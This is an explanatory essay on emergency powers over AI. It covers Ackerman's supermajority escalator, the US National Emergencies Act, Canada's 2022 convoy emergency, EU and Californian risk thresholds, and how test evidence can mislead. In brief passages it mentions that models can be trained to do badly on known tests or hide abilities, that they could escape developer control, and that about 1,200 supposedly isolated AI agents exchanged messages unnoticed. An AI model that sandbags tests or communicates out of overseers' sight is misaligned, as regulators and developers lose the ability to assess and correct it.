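The emergency reaches the last step after roughly six and a half months. Both chambers must approve each extension, so 21 senators could also end it at that point. Ackerman said in The American Prospect that he had "no stake in these particular details". In the longer essay, he would let the first majority vote authorize the emergency for up to three months.

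Each rise in the threshold is meant to change how people behave before the vote. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers mildly. A legislator who voted for the emergency in the first week, when people were frightened, can later vote against an extension without looking weak, because he has already shown that he takes the threat seriously. A governing party also finds it harder to campaign as the country's saviour when the emergency depends on its opponents' consent.

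A president who needs the votes of 80 per cent of the legislature also has a reason to hide anything embarrassing. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties the majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and require the executive to let those committees see every document immediately. The committees would decide what to share more widely, and would report to the whole legislature before each vote, in secret session if necessary. When the emergency ended, an inquiry led by the opposition would have a year to publish a report. A government could not escape the escalator by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another the next day, because the threshold for a new emergency would start at the level the last one had reached and come down gradually over the following months.

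South Africa had already adopted a simple version. Its National Assembly can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once, for up to three months, by a simple majority. Every later extension needs 60 per cent. Ackerman admired this but pointed out that the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency indefinitely on its own. It has held 159 since the 2024 election, so it would now need votes from other parties. A supermajority rule restrains a government only while no single party holds enough seats to meet it. Hungary's governing party had two-thirds of the seats in March 2020 and used them to let the prime minister rule by decree during the pandemic with no end date, though parliament ended this in June.

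An escalator attached to one power may also just push officials towards another. South Africa's government never declared a state of emergency under the constitution during the pandemic. Instead, it declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend this month by month without a vote in parliament, and it stayed in force from March 2020 to April 2022. US officials had a similar choice in June 2026 and used an export-control letter, which didn't require anyone to declare an emergency.

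### The case against the escalator

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, a reply to Ackerman, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) doubt that his scheme would work and that it would be worth having if it did.

Their first practical objection is that politicians will find it hard not to declare an emergency once the law has a formal category for one. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping centre, few legislators would want to tell the victims' families that the attack was too small to count. After several declarations that look unnecessary in hindsight, the public may start to treat them as theatre. Even a successful escalator allows long emergencies. If attacks came every five years and each led to six months of special powers, the country would spend a tenth of its time in a state of emergency.

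Tribe and Gudridge also think that the repeated votes could make legislators more extreme. People who broadly agree tend to move towards a stronger version of their shared view as they deliberate, and those with doubts may suppress them when most of their colleagues seem certain. A rising threshold might therefore draw independent-minded members into the majority, though Tribe and Gudridge admit that nobody can know this in advance. In the present Congress, too little agreement seems the more likely problem. The minority party in the House nearly always has more than 175 members, so if the parties vote as blocs it can end any emergency at the 60 per cent stage, about ten weeks after it began. That would end emergencies declared on a pretext, but also those responding to a danger that lasted longer than ten weeks.

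Another objection concerns which powers an emergency would grant, since Ackerman writes mostly about detaining suspects. If the law lists the powers in advance, it may include some the president does not need and omit one he does. If Congress chooses them during the emergency, it will be balancing security against liberty when people are most frightened. Tribe and Gudridge suspect that much effective counterterrorism is dull, permanent work, such as translating and comparing intelligence, and that it calls for narrow powers that are always available. This point is strong for AI, because authority to demand a safety test or hold back one dangerous function of a model could be permanent without doing much harm, while authority to shut down all of a company's products could not.

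They also point out that Ackerman's emergency can begin only after an actual attack. He requires one because an attack is public knowledge, unlike a secret warning. But an emergency power over AI is meant to stop a model before anyone is harmed, so this requirement would rule out most uses of it, including the government's action in June, which was based on a warning.

Their deepest disagreement is about rights. Ackerman relies on legislative votes because he thinks that judges give way in a panic, as they did in *Korematsu*, and that clever lawyers can stretch any written standard. Tribe and Gudridge reply that the scheme sets aside a large body of constitutional law just when people need it. They add that it still depends on judges, who would have to enforce the time limits and the ban on torture without most of the principles they normally reason from. Their objection seems right about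 the people an emergency harms directly. A vote in Congress on whether an emergency should continue does not help a person or company that officials have wrongly identified as dangerous.

Ackerman concedes that his proposal could not bind Congress permanently, because it would be an ordinary statute that a simple majority could repeal, with the president's signature, the day after an extension failed. He expects that legislators would hesitate to repeal in a panic a framework they had adopted in calmer times. The supermajority rules also raise a constitutional difficulty. He defends them on the ground that the Constitution allows Congress to suspend habeas corpus only in exceptional conditions. Congress's powers over trade and exports carry no such restriction, so the argument would not easily extend to a law on AI.

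### The National Emergencies Act and the veto

US law sets time limits, requires reports and gives Congress a role, but it puts the burden on those who want to end an emergency. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after a Senate committee found that four emergencies, one dating from 1933, were still in force and kept some 470 special powers in effect. Under the Act, the president can declare an emergency alone. It lapses after a year unless he renews it by publishing a notice and informing Congress. Each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. When Ackerman wrote in 2004, neither chamber had ever done so, and the courts had declined to make them.

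Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, using a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ruled this out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about deportation. A law had let either chamber cancel certain decisions by immigration officials, and the House had cancelled their decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to comply, so it now needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, and the president can veto that resolution.

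The president who declared the emergency will usually veto a resolution to end it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so the president can continue the emergency with the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators. Under the last step of Ackerman's escalator, 88 representatives could end it, because the escalator requires a supermajority to continue an emergency rather than to end one.

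The border emergency of 2019 shows why it matters whether Congress must vote to approve an emergency or to end one. On 15 February, after Congress had refused him most of the money he wanted for a border wall, President Trump declared that a "border security and humanitarian crisis" threatened core national security interests (proclamation quoted in Weitzman 2021). The House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 to end the emergency, but the president vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds of those voting. If the law had required a simple majority to approve the emergency, the same members could have ended it within weeks.

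Congress has ended an emergency when the president was willing. In April 2023 President Biden signed a resolution that ended the COVID-19 emergency about a month before he had planned to end it. A House majority that supports the president can also avoid voting on a resolution. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for resolutions against one of the emergencies behind the tariffs, which suspended the deadline that would have forced a vote.

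As a result, roughly 50 emergencies were in force in early 2026, many of them old. In 2025 the president was still renewing declarations from 1979 over Iran, from 1994 over the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and from 2001 over the September 11 attacks. Their age alone does not prove abuse, since many support sanctions that both parties favour and the foreign conduct behind them has often continued. But the law no longer distinguishes a sudden danger from a settled foreign policy.

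Congress could reverse the default without Ackerman's supermajorities and without violating *Chadha*. A statute could let an emergency begin but have it lapse after 30 days unless both chambers pass a measure approving it. The House rejected a similar amendment in 1975. Senator Mike Lee's 2019 bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, revived the idea but exempted emergencies that rest only on IEEPA, the foreign-threats statute used for the great majority of declarations.

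### Do emergencies damage democracy, and do sunset clauses work?

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The figure is relative, so it does not mean that three in four emergencies led to decline. Causation is also uncertain. A country with riots or an insurgency is more likely to declare an emergency and more likely to lose its democracy for other reasons, and a leader who already plans to dismantle democracy may use an emergency to do it. The last possibility is itself a reason for safeguards, but it suggests that they would have to bind leaders who are looking for a way around them.

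Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have studied whether the wording of emergency laws makes any difference. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, they compared the world's emergency clauses. They built an index from six elements of each country's provisions and statistically grouped the constitutions into six types. *Emergencies* (2022) applied this work to natural disasters and found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. Basic rights also suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

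The finding about deaths surprised the two economists. They favour the explanation that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries that write strong emergency powers into their constitutions may differ from others in ways the statistics don't account for. The result is weak evidence that strong powers increase deaths, though it is better evidence against assuming that they must save lives.

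Sunset clauses make a power or an order lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. Most of the evidence on them consists of case histories, and the results are mixed. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism Act in November 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, and limited it to six months. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. The US Congress gave 16 provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It extended the other two several times, then let them lapse in March 2020. In Canada, two police powers created in 2001, preventive arrest and compelled testimony, expired in 2007 after the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. The same government brought them back in 2013, after winning the majority it had lacked in 2007.

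These cases are famous, so they are an unreliable guide to how often emergency powers are renewed, but they suggest that a sunset clause's effect depends on who controls renewal. The powers lapsed where a legislature had to vote for them and the government could not count on winning. They continued where the government controlled the vote, as British governments usually do, or where the president could renew them alone, as with US national emergencies. An expiry date that the holder of the power can extend by notice is mostly a filing requirement, though it still forces officials to reconsider now and then. The June order against Anthropic, issued "until further notice", and the AI shutdown bills set no expiry date, so they don't require even that.

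### Canada's Emergencies Act in 2022

Ackerman singled out Canada for its more sophisticated emergency statute, which had its first real test eighteen years after he wrote. The Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced a wartime law that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had used in 1970 to detain hundreds of people during a separatist kidnapping crisis. Under the Act, the cabinet can declare a public order emergency at once, but the declaration lapses after 30 days unless the cabinet and Parliament extend it. The government has seven sitting days to ask both chambers to confirm the declaration, and either can end it by voting no. Twenty members of the Commons or ten senators can force a debate on revoking it. The government must set up an inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days of that date.

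On 14 February 2022 Justin Trudeau's government invoked Canada's Emergencies Act against the "Freedom Convoy", a protest against pandemic rules in which truck drivers had occupied the centre of Ottawa for more than two weeks and others had blocked border crossings. The declaration let police clear designated areas and banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The Commons confirmed it on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. Two days later, with the streets clear and the Senate still debating, the government revoked the declaration, ending the emergency after nine days.

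It is hard to say how much credit the Act deserves for that. The police operation had worked, so the government had little further need for the powers. But the government also faced a Senate vote it might have lost, and it knew an inquiry would follow. Those pressures existed because the Act put the burden of continuing the emergency on the government.

The later reviews disagreed. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the mandatory inquiry, heard weeks of public testimony, including from the prime minister. In February 2023 he reported that the government had met the legal threshold, but said he had reached this conclusion reluctantly and that reasonable people could differ. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable and that some of the measures had violated protesters' rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026, almost four years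 after the emergency ended. The inquiry was faster and obtained cabinet evidence that a court might never have seen, but only the courts could declare the government's action unlawful. Neither came soon enough to help people whose accounts were frozen, and correcting individual mistakes requires a much faster remedy.

Much of the dispute was over how to read the Act's test for a public order emergency. The Act takes that test from the statute that governs Canada's intelligence service, which defines "threats to the security of Canada" and requires, in the relevant part, serious violence or the threat of it. The service had concluded that the convoy did not meet that definition. Its director nevertheless advised the prime minister to invoke the Act, reasoning that the cabinet could read the same words more broadly. Rouleau accepted the broader reading, but the courts rejected it.

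## Who decides which AI is dangerous?

The Canadian dispute depended on a definition that Parliament had borrowed from another statute. A law on dangerous AI has the same difficulty, with the added problem that experts disagree on how to measure the danger. The definition can be set by a statute, a regulator's rule, a minister's judgement at the time, or a developer's own safety framework.

| Where the definition sits | Who can change it | How fast | Abuse or error it invites |
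|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Usually months or years | The definition goes out of date; companies lobby for a convenient number before the vote |
| Regulator's rule | The regulator, often subject to a legislative veto | Months | The regulator updates too slowly, or widens its own remit |
| Minister's judgement | The minister alone | Hours | Panic, pretexts and selective enforcement |
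| Developer's framework | The company | As soon as it publishes a new version | The company lowers its standard in order to release a product |

Most systems mix these approaches. The European Union sets a numerical threshold in law and lets a regulator change it. California defines catastrophic harm in law but leaves developers to decide which capabilities could cause it. The AI Kill Switch Act would define its trigger, a "covered incident", in statute, whereas the June order against Anthropic rested almost entirely on a minister's judgement.

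### Why legislators count computing power

Legislators usually start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate it.

An auditor can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model. If a company runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent of that peak, they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second in total. They reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. For a standard language model, training compute is also roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100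 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore also takes about 10^25 operations. If the two estimates differ widely, the auditor knows something is wrong with the declaration.

Compute is also useful to a regulator because the company can estimate it before training starts, and the cloud provider that rents out the chips may be able to confirm it without seeing the company's secrets. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

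Training compute is much less useful as a measure of danger. Better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. If they halve it every year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 takes about an eighth of that in 2026, so a model with that capability falls well below the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that the link between compute and capability has also weakened because companies now get better answers by letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it, and train new models on material that older models generated. Erben and colleagues still call compute the best proxy available before release.

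Tests of what a model can do are closer to the law's purpose, but they are harder to verify. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to combine scores from several standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. The scores would be weighted by principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination accounting for most of the variation between models. The result is reproducible, but it measures general ability, and a model that is good at mathematics may or may not be able to help someone make a pathogen.

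Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid that problem but create others. The result depends on how skilfully the testers prompt the model, which tools they give it and how many attempts they allow. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, and a later user may find a prompt that reveals it. A company can also train its model to do well or badly on a known test. Because disputes over test results are about the testers' judgement, they leave more room for dishonesty by officials or companies than disputes over compute figures, which are mostly about arithmetic.

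One compromise is to use compute to choose which models to test, then decide what happens to them based on the results. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend something similar, reserving the more expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses.

Even that would not have settled the June case. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same training compute and nearly the same raw capabilities, and the dispute was over Fable's safeguards. A definition meant for emergencies therefore has to cover both the underlying model and the product people use, including its safeguards.

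### The EU procedure

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine providers that fail to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can enter the category. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

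This definition ranks models against each other and does not measure danger directly. Erben and colleagues would go further and use the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, which would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But if all 20 could help someone build a weapon, the twenty-first probably could too, and a model does not become safer when it drops down the ranking.

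The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will pass it. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the duty can arise before the model exists. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission must reject the argument if the evidence is insufficient.

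According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts a provider's argument, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties count from the moment the model passed the threshold. A company that ignored them while waiting would be taking a serious risk, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. This default suits duties such as testing and reporting, which cost a large company money but do not close its business. It would be much harsher if the consequence were a shutdown.

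The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
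- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The criteria on reach reflect a quite different idea of danger. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue that a widely used model can gradually distort public opinion even if it is far from the technological frontier. They concede that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. One of their examples is a biased model that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever a user raises the subject. Such a bias could matter in a product with millions of users, but a government that treated opposition to its own AI policy as a systemic risk would be close to regulating political speech.

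The Act gives a company some protection against this. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, so the maker of a popular but mediocre chatbot could argue that popularity alone is not enough. This protection matters because the Commission can separately require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must contain objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may decline to reassess the model. The procedure therefore doesn't help a company that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence, which would have to go to the EU courts. Article 52 also gives no express right of reassessment to a provider whose model passed the compute threshold and whose initial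 argument the Commission rejected.

The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date. The list helps expose one kind of selective enforcement, because competitors and journalists can notice when a favoured company's model is missing.

### Who can move the EU's threshold?

The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when technological progress makes that necessary. Under the recital behind this duty, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and risk. The Commission can raise or lower the existing threshold or add new ones alongside it.

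To do so, the European Commission adopts a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. *Article 97* requires it to first consult experts designated by the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either stops the change. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes at any time, although changes already in force survive. The US Supreme Court struck down a comparable congressional veto in *Chadha*.

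These checks guard against the Commission redefining danger too freely, but so far it has been criticized for doing too little. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The threshold in the text was still 10^25 at the end of July. An outdated threshold covers more ordinary models as training budgets grow and misses more capable ones as methods improve. Under the delegation procedure, Parliament and the Council can block an update but cannot write one themselves.

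### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Unlike the EU's definition, California's describes the harm itself. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes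 risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form.

That exclusion would have been relevant in June, when Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The narrow list also makes it harder for an official to stretch the term to cover a chatbot's political opinions or its effect on employment. Words such as "foreseeable" and "materially" still require judgement, but SB 53 does not let the state take a model offline, so an official would gain relatively little from a strained reading. A shutdown law would need more precise wording.

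Only the legislature can change these definitions, but from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, which may reduce the delay in updating them. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because its threshold, based on compute and cost, could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on compute but imposes lighter duties.

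New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now much closer to California's law than the version the legislature passed in June 2025. That version set the level of harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amended version uses California's figures of 10^26 operations, $500 million in revenue and 50 people, and drops the ban on release. It also lets an office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. A single definition helps companies that operate in both states, but if it is wrong, both states will miss the same models.

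### Developers' own thresholds

Neither state decides which capabilities are dangerous. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes the developer's own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore fine a developer for breaking the standard it set, but not for setting a low one.

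OpenAI's framework shows how much freedom this leaves. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks under the framework and moved it to its ordinary usage policies. It also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI published these changes and may have had good reasons for them, but nobody outside the company had to agree to them.

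Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Select Committee found the same pattern across the industry in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*. According to a summary of the evidence by SCL, a British association for technology law, developers told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees also described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns.

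*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In these four older industries, unlike in AI, government agencies generally define acceptable risk, and companies must prove that they meet the standard. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires operators to show that the risk of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The French limit is ten times stricter. Britain relies less on fixed numbers and asks operators to keep reducing risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit.

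The comparison is good evidence about who should set the standard, but less useful for deciding what the standard should be. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for a newly released AI model. The British approach may transfer better, because a company must justify its precautions but doesn't need to give an exact probability. It also gives the regulator more discretion, which makes it easier to favour some companies over others.

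Developers know their models best and can respond to a new danger on the day they discover it. If the law prevented them from changing their thresholds, they might hesitate to publish cautious ones. But a company that profits from a release is a poor final judge of its safety. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI itself now says it would prefer democratically accountable standards and independent verification, while pointing out that costly rules can also suit the richest companies.

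### Ministers, experts and *Guardrails for Growth*

The Commons committee would divide the decision among three bodies. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements and could pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. The committee also wants the public to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and how to challenge them.

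The division rests on a sound distinction between technical findings and value judgements. If AISI finds that a model raises a novice's chance of completing one step in making a pathogen from 5 per cent to 15 per cent, that is a technical finding. Whether the model's benefits to medical research justify the increase is a question about values, and a biologist has no special authority to answer it for everyone else.

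In practice the two questions are harder to separate. AISI must choose how many attempts the novice gets, whether the model's safeguards are on during the test, and how much uncertainty to report, and each choice affects whether the result looks alarming. Experts who think a technology is very dangerous can broaden the definition of danger by testing under the worst conditions, perhaps without realising it. An agency whose budget depends on the danger has a reason to keep finding more. Ministers can broaden the definition to please voters, punish a critic or gain leverage in a trade dispute, or narrow it to protect investment.

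Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights would give experts a larger role. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September 2026, its chair, Alex Sobel, calls for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. An independent regulator can build up expertise that a minister may not stay long enough to acquire, and it can treat companies consistently when governments change. But if one body writes the definition of dangerous AI, applies it and punishes breaches, the regulated companies face the same concentration of power that Anthropic faced in June, though with better-informed officials.

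It matters a good deal whether ministers set a general level of risk or rule on particular models. British monetary policy is a useful precedent. The government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England decides the interest rate. The Treasury can give the Bank instructions only in extreme economic circumstances, by an order that both Houses must approve within 28 days and that lapses after three months. If ministers had to publish a risk threshold for all models in advance, and the regulator then applied it to each one, a minister who disliked a company would have no direct way to single it out. The committee's plan would allow this arrangement, but it would also allow a minister to revise the threshold just after seeing a company's test results.

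AISI's independence also matters. It is part of a government department, and without legislation it depends on companies' cooperation. Its advice can enter politics, as when Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of a letter from the institute to senior MPs on 30 November 2026. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read out that uncertainty, but added the more dramatic phrase "tipping point" himself. The institute had given no threshold that a government could act on.

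### When calling something a threat is a claim to power

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed securitisation theory, a theory of how such language works. They treat security as a way of presenting an issue. A speaker makes a securitising move by claiming that something threatens the survival of a nation, a people or humanity, and that ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it. If the relevant audience accepts this claim, the speaker gains permission to break normal rules, for example by acting in secret or overriding rights. An issue can become a security issue this way "not necessarily because a real existential threat exists" but because someone has persuaded others that it does.

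Calling a danger "existential" makes other considerations look petty and, in the formula for when to issue an order, inflates the estimated harm from missing that danger. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can weigh trade-offs and change their minds.

The theory fits the June order fairly well, except that Lutnick did not need to persuade Congress or the public before he acted, because an existing statute had already given him the power. Standing emergency laws can let an official act without first seeking approval that might be refused. Burnham's warning, by contrast, was alarming in tone but led to fairly ordinary proposals. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he asked for human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit.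 A politician can therefore describe a grave danger without claiming exceptional powers, and the claim to such powers needs the closest examination.

Critics reply that some threats, such as an airborne virus, are real whatever anyone calls them. Securitisation theory explains what a warning does politically and mostly leaves aside whether the warning is true, so calling a warning about AI securitisation does not refute it. For example, a developer's warning that its own product is too dangerous for competitors to copy could be both self-serving and correct.

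In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd tries to fill this gap. She argues that exceptional measures can be justified only if the threat is objectively real, the thing under threat deserves protection and the response is proportionate, and that the measures must end when the justification does. These conditions are sensible, but it is difficult to show that an AI threat is real because the feared catastrophe has not happened before. An official who waits for proof may act too late. Weaker evidence can be enough for a temporary restriction, provided that officials have to produce more to extend it.

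The wording of the law can make that evidence easier or harder to demand. Sobel has also introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, a term that usually means AI far more capable than any human. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the bill defines superintelligence by its outcomes, as a system capable of causing serious damage to UK security. A specialised hacking program could meet that test without being superintelligent in the ordinary sense. A minister could then ban it under a law Parliament had passed to prevent human extinction, and would not have to show that extinction was a risk.

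## Who holds the evidence, and who may check it?

Requiring officials to produce more evidence before they extend a restriction helps only if someone outside the dispute can examine that evidence. With AI this is hard because each side holds evidence that the other cannot see. Developers have the models, the usage logs and the results of their own safety tests. Governments have classified intelligence about who is trying to misuse the models, and some have testing agencies whose results they do not have to publish.

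Both companies and governments can win an argument by withholding evidence. A company can publish the tests its model passed and leave out the rest. A minister can claim that intelligence justifies an order but is too sensitive to share. In June 2026, US officials gave Anthropic their evidence only orally. Withheld evidence is harder to get from a government than from a company. A legislature can order a company to hand over its records, but the government usually decides what is classified, and courts are reluctant to overrule it.

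| Evidence | Who holds it | What the holder could hide | Duty to disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-test results | The developer | Failed tests, or how many tests it ran | In the EU, the developer must answer a Commission request; in the UK, disclosure is mostly voluntary |
| The model itself | The developer | Abilities that its own tests missed or that it trained the model not to show | In the EU, the developer must give access for an evaluation; AISI depends on consent |
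| Records of incidents and near misses | The developer, or a business using the model | How close an AI agent came to causing harm | California requires reports of critical incidents within 15 days; near misses are mostly left out |
| Intelligence about hostile users | The government | That the source is weak, or that the report concerns another model | No general duty, though a court may require a summary |
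| Government test results | An agency such as AISI or CAISI | Results that contradict the minister | Legislators can ask; freedom-of-information laws exempt much national-security material |

Sometimes even the holder of the evidence does not know what it contains. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. A duty to hand over records would not have revealed the problem sooner, because nobody had read them.

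### How much one test result proves

Evidence that both sides can see may still prove less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency tests 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the safe ones, which comes to 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones. Only about 27 per cent of the 67 flagged models are dangerous. A minister could truthfully say that the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models, but treating every flagged model as dangerous would be wrong nearly three-quarters of the time.

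The share of flagged models that are dangerous depends heavily on how common dangerous models are among those the agency tests. If the agency tests only models it has been credibly warned about, and 20 per cent of those are dangerous, then about 82 per cent of the models it flags are dangerous. A company and a government can therefore agree on a test result and still disagree about the danger, because they started with different estimates of how likely the model was to be dangerous.

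A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. When the agency retests the 67 flagged models with an equally good test, it can expect to flag about 16 of the dangerous ones again and only two or three of the safe ones. About 87 per cent of the models that fail both tests are then dangerous. But if both tests use the same faulty scoring program, which wrongly flags 40 of the safe models both times, only about 29 per cent of the models that fail both are dangerous, and the second test has added almost nothing. Whoever repeats a test therefore needs access to the model and the freedom to design a different test, not just to rerun the original script.

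A 27 per cent chance of danger can still justify a restriction. Under the formula for when to issue an order, it does so if missing the danger would do more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. A brief suspension does relatively little harm, so one unreplicated test may justify holding a model back for the few days a second test takes, but it is poor grounds for a suspension with no end date.

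Withholding test results can also mislead. If an agency runs 20 independent tests on a safe model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will flag the model as dangerous. An official could publish only that result, which would be true but misleading. A company could likewise publish only aE favourable result for a dangerous model. If each test has a 10 per cent chance of missing the danger, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 will pass the model. A rule on evidence should therefore require agencies and companies to disclose how many tests they ran, as well as the best or worst result.

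### The EU's power to demand evidence

The EU has the most complete legal powers to obtain evidence from developers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep, along with any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These conditions limit speculative requests, since a company can object that a question is unrelated to the stated purpose.

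If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, evaluate the model. The office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, without first finding fault with the company's documents. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. A provider that refuses documents or access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

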